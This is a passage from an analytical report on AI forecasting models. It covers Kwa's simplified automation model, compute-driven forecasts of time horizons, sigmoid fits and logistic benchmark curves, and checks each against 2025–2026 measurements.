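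The authors adjust the model's results to make their own forecasts. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had similarly chosen 2030 when the April model gave December 2028, and now thinks the later date looks more accurate. Anyone who takes a prior from the project therefore has to record whether it is the model's output or an author's adjusted forecast, because switching between them from one year to the next would look like a response to evidence.

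Kokotajlo also said in December 2025 what would change his mind. He would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends continued at their current pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and lengthen them if revenue at most doubled. He also wanted regular measurements of how much AI speeds up coding, which he considered a better basis for extrapolation than time horizons. He expected little useful evidence about takeoff speeds within a year, and thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than the values of particular parameters.

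## An eight-parameter simplification of the AI Futures Model

One of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before, much like the α that titotal criticized in the April model. Changing this parameter can move the forecast date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Thomas Kwa co-wrote the paper that introduced the time horizon, but he considers the measure too poorly defined to settle this parameter's value. In February 2026, he published METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which simplifies the AI Futures Model to eight parameters and leaves out the time horizon. The simplified model tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do and forecasts when that share will reach 99%.

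### The two equations

The first equation describes how research improves algorithms, and the second how better AI takes over research tasks:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = R\,S^{1-\beta}, \qquad R = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}$$

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v\left(\ln(CS) - \ln E_{hac}\right)}}$$

- S is algorithmic efficiency, C is compute, and their product CS is the effective compute of the best AI.
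- L is human research labor, and R is research output.
- f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.
- α and ζ set how strongly research output responds to labor and to compute.
- β sets how much harder further improvements become as S rises.
- E_hac is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks.
- v is the automation velocity, which sets how quickly f responds to effective compute.

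Dividing the first equation by S gives a growth rate of R/S^β. This is the form GATE uses for software, with β in place of φ.

The term L/(1−f) assumes that people work only on tasks AI can't do, and that AI does its tasks fast enough never to delay the work. If AI can do half of the tasks, the same staff can put twice as much labor into each remaining one. The factor 1/(1−f) is called uplift, and here it means that AI helps as much as multiplying the number of researchers by that factor.

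The second equation is a logistic curve, which is a straight line when written in terms of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = v\,\ln\frac{CS}{E_{hac}}$$

With 1/v = 3, effective compute has to rise about 20-fold (e³) to take f from 50% to 73%. Kwa chose the logistic partly for its simplicity. He also finds it plausible that once AI does most of the work, each further unit of progress automates a constant fraction of what remains. Nobody has observed that part of the curve, and a curve that leveled off at 90% might look much the same so far.

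### Parameter ranges

| Quantity | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Labor's share, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labor L | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute C | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slows from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

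Kwa draws the uncertain quantities independently from triangular distributions, whose density rises linearly from zero at one end of the range to a peak, then falls linearly to zero at the other end. Because he draws 1/v, v does not have a triangular distribution. Neither do α and ζ, which he calculates from their sum and labor's share.

E_hac has no separate range because f and v determine it. If AI could do 35% of the tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 3, it needs about 6.4 times as much effective compute to do half of them.

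### What Kwa left out

| Choice in the compact model | In the AI Futures Model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| No separate research taste | Taste improves and speeds up research | Later |
| AI never does 100% of the tasks | The automation curve levels off at 105%, so AI can do all coding | Later |
| No substitution between tasks | Extra work on one task can make up slightly for less on another | Later |
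| AI's own tasks never cause delays | AI is only somewhat faster than people at first | Probably earlier |
| Labor and compute can replace each other more easily | Each limits research somewhat more | Earlier |
| No time horizon | Time horizon sets the compute needed for an Automated Coder | Either |

Kwa means the first three choices to be cautious, although he calls only full automation and substitution "conservative assumptions". His original text also listed a third conservative assumption, that time horizons do not grow faster than exponentially. METR (2026) posted revised wording a day later that omits this assumption because the model doesn't use time horizons.

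Kwa combines labor and compute with a Cobb-Douglas function, the product of powers in the equation for R, so enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. Critics object that unlimited labor with fixed compute would then produce unlimited progress. Kwa replies that the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, too little to affect the results much. He adds that the issue matters most in the fastest simulations, where automation adds labor faster than companies add compute.

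Without research taste, the model also can't forecast how fast AI would improve after research is automated, only when that automation would happen.

### A calculation with constant growth

If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the second equation is enough to estimate the date. Suppose 1/v is 3, AI could do 35% of the tasks in January 2026, efficiency grows fivefold a year, and compute grows 2.6-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 13-fold a year, and the log odds rise by ln(13)/3 = 0.855 a year.

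The log odds are −0.62 at 35% and 4.60 at 99%, so the time needed is

$$\frac{4.60 + 0.62}{0.855} \approx 6.1 \text{ years}$$

This puts 99% automation in early 2032. Going from 35% to 90% takes 3.3 years and the last nine percentage points take another 2.8.

The same calculation gives the following times, in years, for the ends of Kwa's ranges:

| Share automated in January 2026 | 1/v = 1.5 | 1/v = 3 | 1/v = 4.2 |
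|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| 35% | 3.0 | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 5.4 | 7.5 |

The starting share makes a difference of about two years at most, while 1/v makes a difference of five or six. A forecaster with a limited measurement budget should therefore put more effort into measuring how fast automation rises than into measuring its current level.

### What the full model adds

In the full model, the growth rate of efficiency can change. In the first year, more staff, more compute and more automation raise research output about 2.4-fold if α and ζ are at the middle of their ranges. Meanwhile, a fivefold rise in efficiency makes further progress 5^β times harder, or 1.6 times for β = 0.3 and 5 times for β = 1. At first, software progress therefore speeds up if β is below about 0.54 and slows down if β is higher.

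Raising the automated share of research from 35% to 99% multiplies effective labor by 65, but with α at 0.21 this increases research output only 2.4-fold. Compute growing 2.6-fold a year produces the same increase in about 16 months. In the full model, however, growth in compute and staff slows after 2029. Stepping the equations forward with 1/v = 3, a starting share of 35% and the midpoints of the other ranges gives 99% automation in about mid-2033, more than a year later than the shortcut. With midpoints for all the ranges, the date is around the end of 2032.

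Kwa's simulations are consistent with this. Kwa's METR note gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. In most simulations, algorithmic efficiency rises at least 1,000-fold by 2035 and research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold.

Kwa also varied each parameter while drawing the others from their distributions. Higher values of β and 1/v delayed the date most, and the other parameters had modest effects. He explains that labor's share matters little because labor (through automation) and compute both grow quickly, so research output rises whichever gets more weight.

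From this and other variations he concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In his model, 1/v would have to exceed about 3.6 to push the median past that date, and a β of 0.9 alone delays it only to 2034.

This claim is too strong, because the model excludes late dates mainly by capping 1/v at 4.2. In the calculation with constant growth, a 1/v of about 11 would delay 99% automation until 2049. Such a value may well be implausible, but Kwa offers no measurement that rules it out. Removing the time horizon only moves the uncertainty about how hard the remaining tasks are into v, where a narrow range can hide it. Kwa puts little weight on the exact dates, and he spent only about 15 hours building the model and writing it up.

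### How far the model is calibrated

Kwa did only the sampling step of FaIR's three-step calibration (fit, sample and constrain). His ranges are educated guesses based on other timelines models and asking around. His compute path after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model, but he did not fit the other parameters to its runs.

Kwa says the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. His model's median date for 99% automation is 2032, close to the larger model's date of December 2031 for a superhuman coder. But these are different milestones, and part of the agreement comes from the inputs he borrowed from the larger model.

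A forecaster could fit the simplified model by running the AI Futures Model a few hundred times, recording effective compute, research output and the automated share each year, and searching for the eight values that best reproduce each run. This would also preserve correlations between the parameters. The fit should probably stop before AI can do all coding, because Kwa's equations can't reproduce what happens after that point.

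Kwa would like to backtest the model on data from before 2026 but thinks this is probably infeasible. The main effect in the model is automation of AI research, and there was very little of that before 2025.

Even so, a forecaster can use the second equation to estimate earlier shares, as titotal did with the April model. Suppose effective compute also grew 13-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, and AI could do 35% of the tasks in January 2026. The share in January 2024 would have been 2% with 1/v = 1.5, 9% with 1/v = 3 and 14% with 1/v = 4.2. If automation was minimal then, the slow end of the range looks doubtful. This is a weak test because nobody measured the share in 2024 either.

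### Estimating f each year

Kwa suggests estimating f by analyzing transcripts of people using coding agents, running randomized trials of work with and without AI, or asking employees of AI companies about their uplift. In his model, an uplift of 2 means that f is 50%, and an uplift of 4 means 75%.

METR (2026) tried the transcript method, using a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. On average, the model's estimates were within a factor of two or three of human estimates, but METR checked this on only 34 samples. If the model overestimates every task by a factor of two, an uplift of 2 can appear to be 4. A constant error like this would distort the estimated trend in uplift less than the estimated level.

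Randomized trials would be the most convincing, but developers have become reluctant to work without AI, which prevented METR from running one, according to Kwa (2026). That leaves surveys, which are cheap but unreliable. In an earlier METR trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey was little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

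Kwa estimated the uplift another way in July 2026. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, a Cobb-Douglas function gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other.

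The uplift is more sensitive to code quality. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, the uplift falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

This estimate can't be used directly in the February model, because it measures how much faster each researcher works rather than how many extra researchers AI is worth. Treating the two as equal gives an f of 60%. But doubling everyone's speed is usually worth more than doubling the staff, since some work has to happen in sequence. If doubling speed is worth as much as quadrupling the staff, a 2.5-fold speedup corresponds to an uplift of 2.5², or 6.25, and an f of 84%.

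### Estimating v each year

To estimate v, Kwa proposes repeating uplift studies over time, counting how many things AI automates each year, or comparing older and newer AI models on the same work. A forecaster could also guess how long real research tasks are and use time horizons to work out what share of them AI can do, perhaps correcting for the difference between benchmarks and real work.

Two measurements of f are enough for a first estimate of v. Suppose f is 35% and effective compute grows 13-fold over the next year. If f rises to 50%, 1/v is 4.1, and at the same pace 99% automation is 7.4 years away. If f rises to 60%, 1/v is 2.5 and the remaining time is 4.1 years. The uplifts in the two cases are 2 and 2.5, a difference smaller than the error in most of the methods above.

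A forecaster who assumes steady growth can extrapolate the yearly rise in the log odds without estimating v. But as with the ECI, data on f alone aren't enough to tell whether the rise comes from fast growth in effective compute or from a high v. The distinction matters for later years, when compute growth may slow.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the kind of repeated measurement that could help. It estimates that from March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The log odds of success rose by about 1.8 and 2.2 a year, respectively. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, 1/v would be 1.4 and 1.2, both below Kwa's range.

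These figures probably make automation look faster than it is. Tasks differ in difficulty, and the average of many logistic curves with different midpoints is flatter than any one of them. OpenAI's results vary between types of work, from 79% success at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models.

Using time horizons to set v has a similar problem. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks AI can do, and that the gap is growing. If so, v would still be too high after applying a constant correction factor.

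Comparing AI models directly avoids some of this. METR asked six of them to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimized heavily. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. This shows improvement on one task, but a forecaster would need many such tasks to estimate v.

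### A test against Anthropic's progress in 2026

In November 2026, METR published an estimate that is relevant to the whole model. Its main conclusion, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic is improving its AI models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives METR's tentative figure as about 80%, which would mean that AI makes progress roughly 1.7 times as fast.

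Kwa's midpoints imply much less. With constant growth, f rises from 37.5% in January to about 54% in October, an uplift of 2.2. With α at 0.21, research output is then only 18% higher than without AI. Even the most favorable ends of the ranges (f starting at 50%, 1/v = 1.5 and α = 0.35) give an f of 78% and research output 1.7 times as high as without AI. METR's figure covers progress from both compute and software, so software research alone would have to speed up by more than 1.7 times.

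If METR's central estimate is right, either Kwa's ranges for f, v or α are too low or too narrow, or the model leaves out something important, such as AI helping researchers choose better experiments. Reweighting his simulations can't correct this, so a forecaster would have to widen the ranges and draw new samples.

The evidence is too weak to settle the matter. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times with other companies' AI models included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

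The staff survey points further in the same direction. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. Taken literally as uplift, this puts f at 92%, well above Kwa's ranges for October. With α at 0.21, this uplift would make research output 1.7 times as high, which happens to match METR's figure. But self-reports have been wrong before, and the match depends on a value of α that nobody has measured.

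In early November 2026, Kwa's list of posts included no revised version of the model. An update would need to reconsider α as well as f and v, because with a higher α the model could reproduce the same acceleration with much less automation.

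## Forecasting AI time horizons from compute growth

Kwa's model forecasts the share of AI research that AI can do, which nobody measures regularly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use an even smaller model to forecast the 50% time horizon, which METR does measure. The model's only input is the growth of an AI company's computing power, and its forecasts depend on one fitted constant. They built it to estimate how much later AI would reach long time horizons if compute growth slows before 2030.

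### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model has two equations:

$$H = F(SC), \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = k\,S^{1-\beta}X^{\lambda}$$

In the first equation, the time horizon H depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency S times training compute C. F can be any smooth function. The second equation is Kwa's research equation without the labor term. X is the experimental compute researchers use to try out ideas, λ sets how much it helps, and k is a constant. As in Kwa's model, β sets how much harder further improvements become.

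The rest of the derivation uses growth rates. Let g with a subscript be the yearly change in a quantity's natural logarithm, so that a quantity growing threefold a year has a g of ln 3, or about 1.1. The first equation then gives

$$g_H = \gamma\,(g_C + g_S)$$

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

Dividing the second equation by S gives g_S = kX^λS^(−β), and the growth rate of g_S itself is λg_X − βg_S. If algorithms improve slowly compared with the growth of experimental compute, this is positive and they start improving faster. If they improve quickly, it is negative and they slow down. Algorithmic progress therefore settles at

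$$g_S = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_X$$

Finally, suppose the company always divides its research and development (R&D) compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Both then grow at the same rate g as the total, and

$$g_H = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If the equations are right, γ must have been constant too, which makes F a power law. A forecaster then doesn't need to know γ, λ or β separately, because the coefficient on g is a single constant equal to past horizon growth divided by past compute growth.

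For example, a horizon that doubles every 7 months grows 3.3-fold a year. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon, and the doubling time becomes 14 months. Growth in the horizon from 2 hours to 8 hours takes two doublings, or 28 months instead of 14. Halving a growth rate here means halving the logarithm of the annual growth factor, so compute that had grown 3.3-fold a year would now grow 1.8-fold.

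In this model, a one-time cut in compute delays the time horizon by a fixed amount, whereas the delay from slower growth keeps increasing. If a company lost 90% of its R&D compute and then went back to growing it 3.3-fold a year, it would need about two years to regain its old level, and its time horizon would stay about two years behind schedule. The model also makes the horizon drop at the moment of the cut, which is unrealistic because a company keeps the AI models it has already trained.

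Whitfill and colleagues ignore the time that algorithmic progress takes to settle at a new pace because they expect it to be short. Its length depends on β. If λ/β is 0.95 and compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the gap between the current and settled pace halves in about 7 months with β = 1, but in two years with β = 0.3, the low end of Kwa's range. Both of these periods double once compute growth has halved. With a low β, algorithms would keep improving at close to their old pace for years, so the slowdown in compute growth would take longer to show up in the time horizon.

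The historical trends can't confirm that compute drives the time horizon, because any two quantities that grow at constant rates have a constant ratio of growth rates, even if neither affects the other. Testing the relationship directly requires a period in which compute growth changes.

### The missing labor term

The second equation leaves out researchers, both human and AI, so the model cannot represent a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without additional compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say the model applies only while compute is the main bottleneck, or until such an acceleration begins.

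In an appendix, they add human labor with a share a of research input:

$$g_H = \gamma\left[\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}(1-a)\right)g + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,a\,g_L\right]$$

For OpenAI, they use an a of 0.67, a λ/β of 0.95, and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so a 7-month doubling time becomes about 13 months instead of 14. If hiring slows along with compute, as it might if investors cut back on both, horizon growth again falls by 50%.

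The difference is small because human staff grows slowly. AI labor could grow much faster, and it would depend on how capable AI already is, so horizon growth would no longer follow from compute growth alone.

The value of 0.67 is also well above the 0.12 to 0.35 that Kwa assumes for labor's share. With 0.67 and the midpoints of his other ranges, his model puts research output in October 2026 at about 1.6 times what it would be without AI, instead of 1.18 times. The 1.6 figure is close to METR's estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic, so the two models together suggest that Kwa's labor share is too low.

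### A test on two model families

If the horizon follows a power law, a plot of log horizon against log training compute should be a straight line for AI models built with the same algorithms. Lines for families with different algorithms should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues test this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models that come in several sizes.

They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that needs less detailed data than a full evaluation. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. The fit uses a single slope for all 30 data points and a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark.

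The shared slope explains 90.6% of the variation that remains after accounting for the constants (a partial R² of 0.906). The points level off at the top, possibly because all the Llama models trained on the same text, so the larger ones had less text per parameter. Among the AI models in METR's series, the ratio of text to parameters has probably stayed closer to constant. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replace each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss. This raises the R² to 0.949.

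The estimated γ is about 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. A 7-month doubling time then implies that effective compute grew nearly 14-fold a year, close to the 13-fold in Kwa's model. After subtracting the growth of training compute, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year. The 95% interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so the time horizon is weak evidence about algorithmic efficiency.

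A good fit across about four orders of magnitude of compute is encouraging, but it tests only the first equation. The forecasts also depend on experimental compute being what improves algorithms, and comparing models with the same algorithms can't show that. The evidence comes from only two model families, both from 2024 and neither trained in step-by-step reasoning as later models were. Whitfill and colleagues call this evidence broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive.

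There is still some sign of leveling off. If γ can change with compute, R² rises to 0.972 and γ declines as compute grows. This is only weak evidence of diminishing returns, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but letting γ vary changes the forecasts a lot.

### Forecasts under OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues take OpenAI's projected compute spending through 2030 from a September 2025 report in The Information. They assume that spending keeps growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate and that computing gets cheaper as fast as it did from 2018 to 2025. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The table compares the resulting dates with those from extending the historical trend.

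| Task length | Reliability | γ | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | Constant | 2 years |
| One week | 50% | Declining | 7 years |
| One month | 50% | Constant | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | Constant | 7 years |

The delays differ so much because milestones reached before 2028 are hardly affected. If growth falls to a fraction 1/r of its old rate, the remaining progress takes r times as long, so the delay is r − 1 times the time it would have taken at the old rate. If the slowdown starts in January 2028 and the old trend would have reached one-month tasks in mid-2029, a four-year delay means the remaining progress takes 5.5 years instead of 1.5, so r is about 3.7.

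The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it reaches each milestone later. If it is a fifth as long, it runs about 16 months behind on the old trend. Those 16 months all fall in the slow period, which adds more than three years to the delay. A declining γ has a similar effect because it pushes every milestone further into the slow period.

The 80% forecast has another weakness. METR (2026) points out that its 50% and 80% horizons are not fully independent, because both come from a curve with only two parameters. An AI model that gets better at very long tasks can flatten the fitted curve and so lower its own 80% horizon. This may partly explain the gap between Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

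A company can change its spending plan, but Epoch AI has a separate argument that compute growth will slow. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, so they expand in steps and check the returns before each new one. Larger steps also take longer. Buying up to $1 billion worth of chips takes about half a year, building a $3 billion data center takes one to two years, and spending around $300 billion would require new chip factories that take four or five years to build. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year between planning an AI model and releasing it, which would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

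Companies can sometimes build faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data center in 122 days. Epoch AI also notes that a company can keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of its total compute.

The assumption of fixed proportions would fail if training compute grew faster than experimental compute. Suppose training takes a tenth of R&D compute and grows fivefold a year while experimental compute grows threefold. With λ/β at 0.95, the horizon would grow about 18% faster than a forecast based on total compute would predict. This difference in growth rates can't continue for long, because training would eventually take up all the compute.

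### Horizons measured after the forecast

The original METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days with its old tasks and 89 days with a larger set, although it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

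The next table compares later results with a seven-month trend that starts from GPT-5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, and *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus) gives the one for Claude Mythos Preview. For GPT-6 Astra, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information about METR's November update.

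| AI model | Month METR reported it | 50% horizon | Seven-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | About 16 hours | 5.6 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week | 11 hours |

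The individual values are rough. The range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in May. METR has also changed its tasks, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But the later results are all well above the old trend, and Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months.

These results make 2033 look too late for one-month tasks of the kind METR uses. A working month is about 167 hours, or two doublings from a 40-hour week. Even if the doubling time had jumped to 14 months in November 2026, the horizon would pass one month in early 2029. With r at 3.7 and a doubling time of 26 months, it would pass one month in 2031. The forecast's starting level was wrong, and a forecaster can correct that without changing the equations.

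The trend may not extend to other kinds of work, because METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

Data from actual research also give a much shorter horizon. OpenAI reports its agents' success rates on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour research tasks. A logistic curve fitted to these rates, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months.

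This estimate is crude because it uses only two points for each date and the mix of tasks may have changed. Still, it suggests that the horizon on real research is also growing faster than the old seven-month trend, from a much lower level. Naam looks at 80% success instead and finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A compact model could use either series, but it would need a separate starting level and growth rate for each.

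### Did compute growth speed up too?

If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, the acceleration in horizons since 2024 should have come with a similar acceleration in compute. Going from a 7-month to a 3.6-month doubling time nearly doubles the growth rate, so R&D compute that used to grow 3.3-fold a year would now have to grow about tenfold a year.

The published estimates are much lower. The two compute estimates in the table are from Epoch AI, and Whitfill and colleagues derived the efficiency estimate from time horizons.

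| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute spending, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 2.2-fold |
| Training compute of frontier AI models | Fivefold |
| Compute, in Kwa's model until 2029 | 2.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency, estimated | 3.5-fold (1.9 to 37) |
| Algorithmic efficiency, in Kwa's model in January 2026 | Fivefold |

With spending up 2.2-fold, tenfold growth in compute would require each dollar to buy about 4.6 times as much computing after one year, which is very unlikely. If training compute is counted separately and grows fivefold a year, experimental compute grows threefold, and γ and λ/β keep their estimated values, the doubling time is still 6.9 months, which matches the old trend but not the new one.

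To get 3.6 months with the same γ and fivefold growth in training compute, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 32-fold a year. This is inside the interval of 1.9 to 37, but the interval is so wide that this is weak evidence. Alternatively, γ may have risen because reasoning training turns additional compute into longer horizons more effectively, but the Llama and Qwen data can't show whether it has.

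Public data can't separate these explanations. OpenAI's past R&D compute is reconstructed from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, with guesses about which chips the company used and how fully it used them. Training compute for newer AI models is often unpublished. The data are good enough to make tenfold growth implausible, but not to detect a modest acceleration or a shift from experiments to training.

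METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. This is more direct evidence, because METR had access to internal data. According to The Indian Express, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The finding covers one company and rests partly on a benchmark index, Anthropic's version of the ECI, rather than on time horizons.

Experimental compute could explain the acceleration only if it had grown about 45-fold a year, assuming that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute and that the other values are as estimated above. METR instead attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, which the model leaves out.

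Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, draws a similar conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He argues that if more research labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, compute can't be as strict a bottleneck as some economists have claimed. He also thinks part of the acceleration happened because progress became easier, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from success and failure on tasks.

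Davidson still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. The proportional rule could then work better than it has since 2024. For now, a forecaster who uses the rule should probably add a term for AI labor and give the constant a wide range. A constant estimated from 2019–2025 underestimates growth in 2026, and one estimated from 2026 alone would wrongly include AI's growing help with research in the effect of compute.

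### A sigmoid fitted to the same data

Some forecasters expect growth to slow even without a compute slowdown. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fit METR's data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential and then levels off:

$$H(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_0)}}$$

M is the ceiling, s is the steepness, and t₀ is the inflection point, after which the curve gets flatter. The sigmoid fitted to 15 leading AI models released between February 2019 and November 2025 has its inflection point on June 6, 2025. Its mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

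The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fit the horizon itself and then score both curves on that scale. With horizons in minutes, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon adds 144 to the sum of squares, while predicting zero for a four-minute horizon adds only 16, so the last few models determine most of the result. The sigmoid also has one more parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

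A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best AI models had horizons of about two hours around June 2025, the inflection point of this sigmoid, so its ceiling should be around four hours. METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 about seven weeks before the paper appeared. That estimate was only slightly above the ceiling and very uncertain, so it would not have been decisive alone. But the entire uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 is above four hours, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about ten times the ceiling.

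The sigmoid also has the wrong shape. Its growth rate for H is s(1 − H/M), which falls as H rises, so each doubling should take longer than the one before. In METR's estimates since 2024, doublings have instead taken less time.

Ge and colleagues also propose a more complex model, in which one sigmoid represents the basic abilities of language models and a second represents reasoning:

$$H = \gamma_1\,b(t)\,\left[1 + \gamma_2\,r(t)\right]$$

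Here b and r are the two sigmoids, and r applies only to AI models trained to reason. The inflection points are November 2024 for basic abilities and June 2026 for reasoning. Reasoning becomes the main source of growth just as basic abilities level off, so their product can look exponential for a while. Sustaining the growth after that would require another breakthrough of similar size.

This version is harder to reject because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. That exponential, which doubles every seven months from GPT-5, reaches about 7 hours by then, but Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had already reached about 12 and 16 hours. Both forecasts were too low, and GPT-6 Astra's result shows no sign of the predicted plateau.

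Later data can't rule out every sigmoid, because one with a ceiling of a thousand hours would still look exponential today. One reason METR gives for not fitting a sigmoid is that small changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings when only the early part of the curve is visible. For the same reason, a good exponential fit is weak evidence of how long the growth will last.

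## Predicting benchmark scores from training compute and release date

METR has published time horizons for only a few dozen AI models, while thousands of models have percentage scores on standard benchmarks. These scores give a forecaster far more data, but they can't go below 0% or above 100%, so extending a straight-line trend eventually gives impossible values.

### Why forecasters use S-shaped curves

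The usual solution is an S-shaped curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that a score rises roughly in line with a model's capability unless the benchmark is much too hard, when the score stays near 0%, or much too easy, when it stays near 100%. Smoothing the two corners gives an S. With training compute C as the input, the most common version is the logistic curve

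$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b\log_{10}C)}}$$

As in Kwa's model, this is a straight line in log odds. Each tenfold increase in compute adds b to the log odds.

The middle of the curve provides most of the information about b. Suppose an AI model answers 1 of 100 questions correctly. One forecaster believes that b is 1 and another that it is 2:

| Compute | Score if b = 1 | Score if b = 2 |
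|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Current | 1% | 1% |
| 10 times | 3% | 7% |
| 100 times | 7% | 36% |

A model with a tenth of the compute would probably answer no questions correctly in either case, so the forecasters can't use earlier results to determine who is right. If the current score were 50%, the earlier model would score 27% or 12%, and 100 questions would usually be enough to distinguish the two scores.

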